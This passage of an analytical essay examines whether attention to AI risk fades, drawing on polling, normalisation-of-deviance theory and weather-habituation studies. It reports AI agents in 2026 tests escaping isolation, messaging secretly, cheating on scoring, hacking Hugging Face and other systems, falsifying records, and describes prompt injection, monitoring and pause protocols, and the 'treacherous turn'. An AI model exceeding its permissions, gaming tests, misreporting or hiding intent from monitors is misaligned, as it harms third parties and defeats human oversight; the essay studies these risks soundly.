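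The second condition, that a majority or a powerful minority benefits from the cause of the danger, fits AI better than almost any other catastrophic risk. More than a billion people use AI. By Bloomberg's count, five large technology companies had committed over $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, much of it tied to AI. Among Americans who used AI at least weekly in June 2025, 51% expected it to be good for society, about twice the share among all adults. If using AI makes people more favourable towards it, concern should fall as AI spreads.

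People who already like AI may use it more, rather than coming to like it through use. Pew's results for young adults count against the idea that using AI makes people comfortable with it, because most young adults use chatbots and their concern has risen by 26 points since 2022. The benefits and costs of AI also fall on different people. A family near a new data centre may pay more for electricity while the profits go elsewhere, so it has reason to keep complaining.

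Downs's third condition is that the problem is dull, or has become so. AI isn't dull yet, because new models and incidents keep appearing. So one of the three conditions clearly holds, one holds in part and the third doesn't hold. Attention to AI risk should last longer than it did for most of Downs's examples, but powerful opponents make it harder to turn that attention into rules.

### Has attention simply tracked the danger?

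A rival explanation is that people paid more attention when AI became more capable or caused more trouble. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were large advances, and the incidents of July 2026 were real. If so, the surges were sensible responses to news, and a later fall might be sensible too.

Worry about jobs fits this explanation quite well. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, as AI took on more kinds of work. Other polls show smaller rises, and YouGov (2026) found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026.

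Fear of extinction fits it less well, because that fear fell in 2024 while models were improving. People who had expected disaster soon could reasonably have become somewhat less worried when none came, but 20 months without a disaster is weak evidence of safety. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that there was no danger or a 20% chance of disaster each year should still have put the probability of danger at 41% after those 20 months. With a 2% yearly chance, the figure is 49%. The comparison with polls is loose, because these are one person's probabilities and polls measure how many people are worried. Still, a fall of more than a fifth in the number of worried people looks larger than the evidence warranted.

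The danger also didn't grow a hundredfold between Sharma's post in February 2026 and Coxon's in September. Lichtenberg suggests that an "availability cascade" explains part of the difference in response. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein describe this as a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and repeat it to others. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the response isn't evidence of whether Coxon was right.

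Party politics is another problem for the rival explanation. Liberals and conservatives have seen the same models and incidents, yet only liberals became more worried about extinction. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. If concern depends on party, it could rise or fall with the next change of government, regardless of the danger.

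Both surges probably had mixed causes. Real events started them, while politics, repetition and local anger over data centres helped determine how large they became.

### What would tell the two apart?

The most useful data would come from a period in which AI keeps advancing but few incidents make the news.

| What happens | If attention tracks the danger | If attention follows the cycle |
|---|---|---|
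| Two years of more capable models and few visible incidents | Concern holds steady or rises | Concern falls |
| An incident as serious as those of July 2026 | A similar response each time | A response that depends on what else is in the news |
| Good evidence that new safeguards work | Concern falls afterwards | Concern has already fallen |

Pollsters would need to keep asking the same questions, word for word, even in years when no client is interested. YouGov already has a 2023 baseline for its question about the end of the human race. Repeating that question nationally in 2027 and 2028 would be more useful than another poll with new wording and a higher result.

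AI incidents are hard to count because people report more of them when AI is in the news. The AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers, held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them in October 2025. To correct for changes in reporting, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes dividing the number of incidents by a measure of use, such as miles driven by driverless cars, and dating incidents by when they happened instead of when someone reported them. It then uses Google search data to separate a real rise in risk from a rise in reporting. Researchers could then check whether public concern follows the corrected rate of incidents or the volume of news.

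Shen found that one group of AI-risk stories peaked mainly around political events, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and new executive orders. If politicians create much of the news that keeps them interested, attention could rise for a while without any new danger and drop quickly once they move on.

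## Are AI developers coming to treat warning signs as normal?

AI developers passed over several warning signs before the summer of 2026, when they disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Since then, OpenAI has stopped work over a smaller problem than those it let pass in May. NASA, by contrast, came to tolerate larger problems with its O-rings. But OpenAI's new caution is only a few months old and may not last. Drug companies also became more careful after a serious error, but only for a while.

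### The case for drift

Barkett and colleagues argue that frontier developers face all four conditions that led to past disasters. Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like delay. When a company releases a model and nothing terrible happens, it takes this as proof that the model and its tests are sound, which makes stricter tests harder to argue for. Safety researchers may find a problem but lack the power to stop a release. Developers also write, run and enforce their own safety rules, much as Boeing's employees certified their own aircraft.

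AI developers may be in a worse position than NASA or Boeing. NASA had mature procedures before it drifted away from them, and Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, but no leading AI developer is much more than ten years old. People learn the skills to check a model by building one, so outsiders fall further behind each year.

The argument is harder to test without mature standards, though. Vaughan's theory is about departures from a standard, and in a young industry whatever companies do can become the standard. The clearest standards available are the developers' own, such as their published safety promises and the limits they set for their experiments.

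Barkett and colleagues admit that the evidence is consistent with drift but doesn't prove it. Safety staff could also resign, and safety policies could be rewritten, at organisations learning under difficult conditions. As with the shuttle, the full record usually comes out only after a disaster. AI developers also know far more about the danger than NASA did, since they employ large safety teams and publish research on how their systems might fail. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness doesn't help if the organisation stays the same. The loss of Columbia gives this some support, because NASA had 17 years to learn from Challenger.

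### Shipping a known flaw

The security researcher Johann Rehberger made a narrower case in 2025 about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI assistant reads and may follow. Nobody has found a complete defence. Rehberger argues that companies nevertheless let assistants take important actions and gradually drop human checks because "it worked last time" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*).

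Prompt injection is closer to the O-ring case than most of what Barkett and colleagues describe, because the companies know about the flaw. In December 2025, two months after releasing a web browser with a built-in AI agent, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

A company can sell a product with a known flaw without being complacent. Almost all software has known flaws, and the company can limit the damage by restricting what an AI assistant may do without approval. It becomes complacent when it removes the approval step because no attack has succeeded, without having improved the defences. The lack of successful attacks is especially weak evidence of safety here, because attackers choose when to strike. They have little reason to attack an assistant that only summarises emails, but more once it can make payments.

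### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It intended to keep the AI agents apart from one another and off the internet, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the sequence of events.

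| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet during training | One team noticed in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what it had found |
| 4–8 July | Brought down a shared internal service | Repaired and rebuilt the service, then resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Found new ways to communicate and get online, and broke into Hugging Face | Had no monitor reading the agents' reasoning in these tests |
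| 13–19 July | Broke into OpenAI's own research computers | Began stopping the tests after a security alert on 19 July |

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Some noted in their reasoning that this went beyond their task but carried on, while others refused to take part.

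The repair in early July resembles NASA's early fixes for the O-rings. Staff fixed the immediate fault and resumed testing without understanding the larger problem. But the leaders didn't know that agents were communicating secretly, so they hadn't decided it was acceptable. This looks more like structural secrecy than people getting used to a warning.

Cheating by models is a better example of a familiar warning sign. OpenAI says researchers have known about this problem for a decade. The company later found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had rewarded them. Staff who think of cheating as an old nuisance may not notice when it becomes dangerous. Barkett and colleagues recommend investigating each odd behaviour instead of treating it as part of a risk the company already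 accepts.

It had also become normal to test models without the protections that customers' versions have. This is reasonable because a test should measure what a model can do at its worst, but it leaves the isolation of the test environment as the main defence. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this kind of test. A good record with customers was therefore weak evidence that the tests were safe.

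Boeing made a similar mistake. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Boeing told regulators MCAS's good record on a military tanker was enough evidence that the flight-control system was safe on the 737 MAX, where it worked differently.

OpenAI also had some warning from outside. In February and March 2026, METR had studied agents used inside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to URIBurner's summary of that work, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR concluded that such agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations, but not ones that would survive a determined effort to shut them down.

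### Anthropic's incidents

*5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in. A week later, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. One model had published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded.

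Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, which the first search had missed. In all four, the models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

The January incident went unnoticed until August, which is evidence of poor detection rather than normalisation, because people can't get used to something they haven't seen. The causes Anthropic gives are more relevant. Besides the security failure, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incident to two flaws in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both flaws in its published reports on earlier models.

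The paperwork before each space shuttle launch also recorded O-ring erosion. Still, a company that publishes its models' flaws shouldn't be judged more harshly than one that keeps quiet. Companies should be judged on whether anyone had decided how bad a flaw could get before testing had to stop.

Meta has disclosed a similar incident, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. When several companies have similar accidents within months, the cause is probably a shared practice rather than one careless team. In this case, Anthropic says it is standard to run models without their usual cyber safeguards in such tests.

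### What changed afterwards

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and paused part of its training for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in August. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. This monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the training and tests it covers.

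If the new system raises a top-level alarm, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced, because staff now have to show that it is safe to continue.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. In May, agents had also reached the internet without permission, but training had continued. OpenAI therefore became less tolerant of much the same warning sign within four months, which is strong evidence of learning. The September incident also shows that repairs made in August hadn't fully worked.

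OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, proposes that developers be required to document why a major training run is safe before continuing it. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI describes that as an aspiration. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that by November, OpenAI was training its most advanced models without internet access and could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

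These measures have weaknesses. The monitors rely partly on models' written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect why a model acts, as Fortune (2026) points out. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the agents' records it evaluated. OpenAI also judges its own evidence. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on severe risks, an internal group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject the group's advice.

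In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its own incidents had happened in tests that ran without the cyber safeguards on its released models. People who see a near miss as proof of resilience tend to take fewer precautions afterwards, but Anthropic tightened its security and searched its records far more widely.

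### How independent was the investigation?

Both companies published accounts of what had gone wrong, and OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the evidence on its premises for six days. NASA was less open than this about the O-rings before 1986. But OpenAI chose which dates the researchers could investigate and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

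METR also acknowledges that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this concern affected some of its editing and redaction decisions. The National Transportation Safety Board doesn't have this problem, because airlines can't refuse its investigations. In November OpenAI invited METR and three other groups to assess its models on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, but the groups still need OpenAI's invitation.

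### What staff say

Several safety researchers left frontier developers between 2024 and 2026 and said that standards had slipped as one release after another went well. Barkett and colleagues suggest comparing these accounts with the dates of policy changes and product launches. The accounts are useful but one-sided, because worried people are more likely to resign publicly, and those who stay have careers and shares to protect.

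On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in tests. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

Employees telling reporters they are afraid is evidence of danger, but it fits normalisation poorly. Unlike the NASA engineers in Vaughan's account, these employees haven't come to see the warning signs as normal. They are more like Thiokol's engineers in late 1985, whose warnings didn't stop the flights. If that comparison is right, the problem is competition or a lack of authority, and training staff to recognise normalisation would do little to fix it.

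### Do the rules follow evidence or rivals?

Barkett and colleagues propose distinguishing learning from normalisation by looking at how developers revise their published safety policies. Companies that are learning should revise them after new information about safety emerges, while companies that are normalising warning signs should revise them after competitors' moves and make the wording more permissive. The evidence from three changes is mixed.

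| Change | What it did | Apparent reason | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Allowed weaker requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Competition | Normalisation |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Dropped a promise to stop training if it couldn't ensure adequate safeguards | Competition, inaction by governments and unclear test results | Mostly normalisation |
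| OpenAI's training rules, August–November 2026 | Added monitoring, isolation and safety documents | The July break-in and a new model's hacking ability | Learning |

OpenAI's clause of April 2025 made a competitor's behaviour a permitted reason to lower a safety standard, although the company must first confirm that the risk has really changed, say publicly that it is adjusting its rules, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

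Anthropic's revision is harder to classify. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that it made little sense to keep such a promise alone while competitors raced ahead. But the company had also learned that tests for dangerous abilities were often inconclusive, which is a legitimate reason to rewrite a rule that depended on them. The new policy also requires regular public reports on risk.

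A company may loosen a rule because it has learned something, or tighten one only because it panicked after a scare. The reasons companies give are not fully reliable, since few would admit to copying a rival. Companies also revise some rules because of the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act.

Dates alone are even less informative, because competitors release models so often. Suppose a company's rivals release 12 important models a year, at random times. The chance that at least one came out in the 30 days before any given date is

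$$1 - e^{-12 \times 30/365} \approx 63\%$$

Most revisions would then follow a rival's release by coincidence. If normalisation raised the share to 90%, three such revisions in a row would favour normalisation over coincidence by only about 3 to 1, and it would take nine to pass 20 to 1. Researchers would learn more by hiding company names and dates from experts, asking them whether each change made the rules stricter or looser, and only then comparing their answers with what had happened shortly before each change.

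An event can be both a competitor's move and new safety information. OpenAI's disclosure in July was both for Anthropic, and it led to the discovery of four incidents.

The burden of proof has shifted more than once. In March 2025 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised a company post for favouring release unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). By September 2026 OpenAI wanted evidence of safety before training continued. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company has since proposed shared limits for all leading developers, arguing that a company that holds back alone can lose ground. If so, the pressure to relax the new rules will be greatest when a rival is ahead and nothing has gone wrong for a while.

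A more direct test would follow how a company responds to the same kind of warning sign over several years. OpenAI continued after unauthorised internet access in May but paused for 11 days in September. If a similar event in 2029 led to no pause, and OpenAI could point to no new evidence that such access had become less dangerous, that would be normalisation of deviance.

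## Do ever more capable AI systems keep the danger in view?

New AI capabilities seem to keep people uneasy, but mostly about jobs and everyday life, and the unease may last only while people can see progress. Long periods pass between floods or pandemics with nothing to remind people of the danger, whereas AI changes every few months even if nothing goes wrong. Each advance could remind people of the danger, but it could also lead to habituation, in which people respond less and less to a signal that repeats or changes slowly.

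### Why each advance might renew concern

Frequent reminders can work even if each one is weak. Suppose vigilance halves every five years, as in the earlier flood example, so that a fraction $d \approx 0.87$ survives each year. Suppose also that each year's new AI models restore a fraction $q$ of whatever vigilance people have lost. The level just before each reminder then settles at

$$v = \frac{dq}{1-d(1-q)}$$

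If each reminder restores a tenth of the loss, $v$ is about 40%. With a full-scale disaster once every 50 years instead, $v$ averages 13% when the next one arrives. But if people get used to the reminders and each restores 2% of the loss, $v$ falls to about 12%, and yearly advances do no better than the rare disaster.

Unlike a pandemic that hasn't started, AI also affects people's lives between catastrophes, since a company can replace staff with it this year. In a survey commissioned by Anthropic (2026), 64% of Americans feared that AI would cause job losses, the most common fear in every state. The survey questioned 51,993 people in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that an index of feeling about AI stood at 42 out of 100, on the negative side, by October 2026.

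These everyday worries may not keep the catastrophic danger in view. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the warnings of 2023 and rose only in late August 2025, after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers want to mobilise the public, and they tested immediate reactions a year before the incidents of 2026. Still, if they are right, public pressure could produce strict rules on chatbots for children but very few on containing dangerous models.

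Experts could keep the public alert if they grow more concerned as they see AI become more capable. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that people had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but that this time senior colleagues who had stayed at Anthropic openly agreed that the industry might be heading for disaster. But AI experts as a whole have raised little alarm. In surveys from 2024, Pew Research Center (2025) found them far more positive about AI than the public, although both groups worried that government oversight would be too lax.

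### Why people might get used to it

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, and no disaster followed. An open letter in March 2023 called for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and companies have since released many such models. People who remember these warnings as false alarms may discount the next one.

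They would be only partly right to do so. OpenAI had worried about spam and fake news, not the end of the world, and the 2023 letter didn't predict that the next model would cause a catastrophe. But most people hear only the headline version of a warning, which leaves out its conditions. Studies of weather warnings disagree about how much false alarms matter, so it is hard to say how much these episodes have reduced trust.

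Reliance on AI could also weaken vigilance by making restraint harder. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. A company that works this way would lose a lot by switching its agents off for a month, and its staff can't check all the output.

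Most workplaces use AI less than Anthropic does. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) describe American use as "widespread but shallow": people use AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers do. Most employers could therefore tolerate limits on the strongest models for now. If use deepens, the same limits will cost employers more, and Downs's third stage, in which people realise what a solution would cost, will be harder to get through.

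### How quickly people stop remarking on unusual weather

Weather is the closest measured case of people getting used to a danger that keeps changing. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They used a list of words to identify posts about the weather and checked 6,000 posts by hand.

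For each county and week, the researchers compared the number of weather posts with the temperature and with the county's temperatures at that time of year over the previous 15 years. Because some places and seasons had warmed since the 1980s and others had cooled, they could test whether the same temperature drew fewer posts where people had experienced it before. They adjusted for rain, cloud, humidity, the number of Twitter users and lasting differences between counties.

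People posted more when cold weather was unusually cold and when hot, humid weather was unusually hot. After about five years of the same unusual cold, people no longer remarked on it. Unusual heat seemed to lose its novelty even faster, though that estimate is less precise. People apparently judged what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier, especially that of two to four years earlier.

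To test whether people had stopped talking about unusual temperatures because they had adapted, with warmer coats or better air conditioning, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Unusual temperatures still made people gloomier after five to ten years of exposure.

The researchers describe the shifting idea of normal as a weighted average of past temperatures,

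$$B_y = \sum_{k=2}^{8} w_k\, T_{y-k}$$

where $T_{y-k}$ is the temperature $k$ years before year $y$ and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. If the temperature rises by a steady $g$ degrees a year, the gap between this year and "normal" is $g$ times the average age of the remembered years. Suppose the climate warms by 0.05°C a year and that average age is four years. Every year then feels 0.2°C warmer than normal, even after a century in which the temperature has risen by 5°C.

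When Moore and colleagues applied their estimates to high-emissions climate projections, the gap stayed only slightly above zero throughout this century. In about a quarter of years, the weather would seem cooler than normal.

This is strong evidence about what people mention, but weaker evidence about what they believe or want done. An initial analysis linked belief in climate change to temperatures measured against the shifting baseline, but the researchers call for more work on that link. They also suspect people get used to floods, storms and wildfires less easily than to average temperatures.

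### Gradual trends and yes-or-no changes

Presenting the same change differently can make it easier to notice. *Informing the Boiling Frog* describes an experiment in which more than 700 people saw a chart of a fictional town's winters. Some charts showed the temperature, and others showed only whether the lake had frozen each year. Both kinds of chart showed equally strong trends.

People who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more. They even thought the temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen any temperatures. Charts based on real data gave similar results. In a follow-up with about 400 people, the yes-or-no chart made participants more likely to see a sudden shift, and they agreed more closely on when it had happened.

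AI progress includes many yes-or-no changes. The statement "AI agents have broken into a real company's computers" is probably more alarming than a chart of rising scores on a hacking test, even if both describe the same trend. But the sudden shift in the lake chart was partly an illusion, so anyone who presents AI this way should also show the gradual trend. The experiments also measured only first impressions. People can come to see a lake that never freezes as normal too, and Moore's results suggest this might take about five years.

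### Where AI differs from the weather

People seem to judge the climate against the past two to eight years, and it changes little in that time. AI changes far more over such a period, so someone with the same memory should find it much more surprising. But nobody has established that people judge AI over the same period. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may take last month's model as normal.

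Unlike an unusually hot week, which is unpleasant, a better AI model is often useful, so a release that might remind people of a danger also helps them finish their work. Some will conclude that the technology is good for them and stop thinking about the risk.

An advance in AI also alarms people only if they connect it with a danger. People don't need heat explained to them, but they can be amazed by an AI model's mathematics and see no threat in it. Break-ins by AI agents make the connection obvious. They are more like storms than like changes in average temperature, which is a reason to expect people to get used to them more slowly.

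### Does using AI make people less worried?

Americans seem to have got used to AI without coming to like it. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that the share who are more concerned than excited has barely changed since 2023, while the share who are more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026. Similarly, the weather still worsened the Twitter users' moods after they had stopped mentioning it. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Pew's Eileen Yam described people who are willing to use AI for daily chores but remain worried about what it will do to society.

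Using AI may make some of its dangers feel more personal. Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, analysed answers from about 5,100 American workers in a December 2022 Pew survey. About 71% expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general, but only 40% expected one on themselves. People who expected a major impact on workers in general were more likely to expect one on themselves than people who didn't, by about 40 percentage points among light users of AI and about 50 points among heavy users.

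Ford concludes that familiarity makes the risk feel personal. But the survey question was about a "major impact", which some heavy users may have been looking forward to. ChatGPT was also only about two weeks old at the time, so most of them can't have had much experience with modern chatbots.

More recent evidence on jobs points the same way. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that users of its Claude models who reported the largest gains in speed were more concerned that AI would displace workers. The respondents chose to use Claude and to answer the survey, so they don't represent workers in general.

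People who use AI a lot seem to worry more about their jobs but less about what AI might do to humanity. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of the public, people who used generative AI more were less likely to think that AI with experiences of its own would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without them. Frequent users in YouGov's 2025 poll were also more hopeful about what AI would do for society. All of these studies compare people at one point in time, so they can't show that use changed anyone's attitude.

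A before-and-after survey at Harvard gives better evidence on how people react to arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers 89 people who attended a talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the study's two authors. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or something similarly bad rose from about 50% before the talk to about 70% after it.

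| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so the experienced listeners weren't already too worried to raise theirs further. Habituation is one explanation, but a simpler one is that they had already taken the arguments into account and had no new reason to change their estimates. This audience had chosen to hear a talk about AI killing everyone, and heard arguments rather than demonstrations of a new capability.

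A more direct experiment would show some people a new AI capability and others an old one, then question both groups again after a few months. Repeating it with the same people for each generation of models would reveal whether they react less each time.

### What insiders expect

People at a frontier developer expect much faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of responding Anthropic staff thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

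A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), adds that the two groups, 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff surveyed in August, largely agreed about what AI can do now. So knowing what today's models can do doesn't seem enough to make people expect much more from the next ones. Staff may expect more because they have seen several generations of models up close, though people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company.

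When pollsters repeated the public survey in late September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%. The second survey came shortly after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, but the question was about AI's abilities, not its dangers, so advances in AI are at least as good an explanation for the rise. Other expectations hardly moved, with the economic growth implied by the median person's answers rising only from 5.4% to 5.6%. Because people can expect powerful AI without fearing it, the gap between staff and public expectations doesn't show which group is more worried.

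### Would a warning shot be enough?

A warning shot is a limited AI incident that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no advance would make everyone agree it was time to worry about AI as generally capable as humans.

Yudkowsky's essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where people were filling in forms. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works largely because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He sees no such alarm for AI. Experts will disagree about what each advance means, and anyone who reacts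 early will risk embarrassment.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, disputed this in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). Grace argued that people often ignore real fire alarms, and that societies often respond to dangers as evidence and arguments build up, without any single alarm. Fear of embarrassment is real, but there are other ways to reduce it, such as having respected people speak first. Grace also thought the metaphor could do harm if it led people to wait for an alarm.

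In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Soares raised a different doubt, that governments may respond badly even to a warning everyone recognises. Soares argued that COVID-19 should have made them stop experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but had not. In May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, an American presidential order suspended federal funding for the most dangerous of these experiments. The delay partly supports Soares's doubt, because a response this slow could come too late for AI. However, scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, so it was never a clear warning about laboratory research.

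The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a clearer warning, and even OpenAI called it one. Yet the largest surge of public attention came about seven weeks later, when Coxon resigned and colleagues backed the warning. This fits Yudkowsky's account of the smoke-filled room well. The evidence was already public, but now people who knew the technology said openly that they were afraid. It also fits Grace's suggestion that respected people can help others speak up without an alarm.

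Soares's doubt is harder to dismiss. OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened its rules, which is more than a pure pessimist would have predicted. By early December, governments had responded mainly with investigations, lawsuits, promises and proposals. These may lead to binding limits on dangerous models, but five months is too short to tell. The incident also did little visible damage, so the response to it can't show what people would do after one that killed people.

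### If progress slows or moves out of sight

If people judge AI as they judge the weather, their surprise depends on how fast it has changed recently, while the danger depends on what it can do. Suppose, for example, that AI improves by one unit a year for ten years, and people compare each year's AI with the average from two to eight years earlier. Their surprise in year 10 is then five units. The table shows what happens if the public sees no further progress after that.

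| Years since visible progress stopped | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public surprise | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Actual capability, if progress really stopped | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Actual capability, if it continued in private | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |

Surprise would fall faster if the most recent years counted for more, as they do in Moore and colleagues' estimates. The example leaves out incidents, job losses and everything else that might keep people worried.

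A real plateau in AI capabilities would justify some relaxation. Each year without a serious incident would add evidence about much the same systems, which doesn't happen while every new model is more capable than the last. Engineers would also have time to find flaws and build defences. But the danger can grow even after the best models stop improving, because an ability that only a few companies have today could become cheap enough for almost anyone to use. The public might lose interest while access is spreading.

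Keeping the strongest models inside companies would be worse for public awareness, because the danger could grow while the public saw nothing new. Staff would still see it, but fewer people would have the evidence, and those who did would have to consider their jobs, shares and confidentiality agreements before speaking. Anthropic's survey already shows a wide gap in expectations, even though the public can use fairly recent models.

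California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, so they can alert officials but not voters. Secrecy protects details that could help an attacker, but a company could publish a short list of the dangerous tasks its best internal model can do. The list would reveal much less than the full assessment, and it would let the public see when a model became able to do a new one of these tasks.

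### If the first large failure is the last

Warning shots can help only if they come before an unrecoverable failure. Suppose that people can recover from a share $s$ of serious AI failures and that failures are independent. The chance of getting at least $n$ warnings before the unrecoverable failure is $s^n$. If people can recover from nine failures in ten, there is a 90% chance of at least one warning and a 73% chance of at least three. If they can recover from only half, the chances are 50% and 12.5%. A society that needs three scares before it acts is taking a much larger risk than one that acts on the first.

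The share of failures that serve as warnings may fall as models improve, because a more capable system can do more damage before anyone stops it. Most warnings would then come early, from weaker models, when people can most easily dismiss them as bugs.

A dangerous model might also hide the warning signs. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system with harmful goals behaves well while it is weak, because it expects people to shut it down otherwise, and acts on those goals only once it can succeed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not wait in this way. Training models not to be reckless would remove a real danger, but it would also remove the kind of incident that alarmed people in 2026. If there were fewer incidents in 2028, the models might be safer, or they might only be better at choosing when to act. Developers could not tell which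 by counting incidents, so they would need to test how models behave when they believe that nobody is watching.
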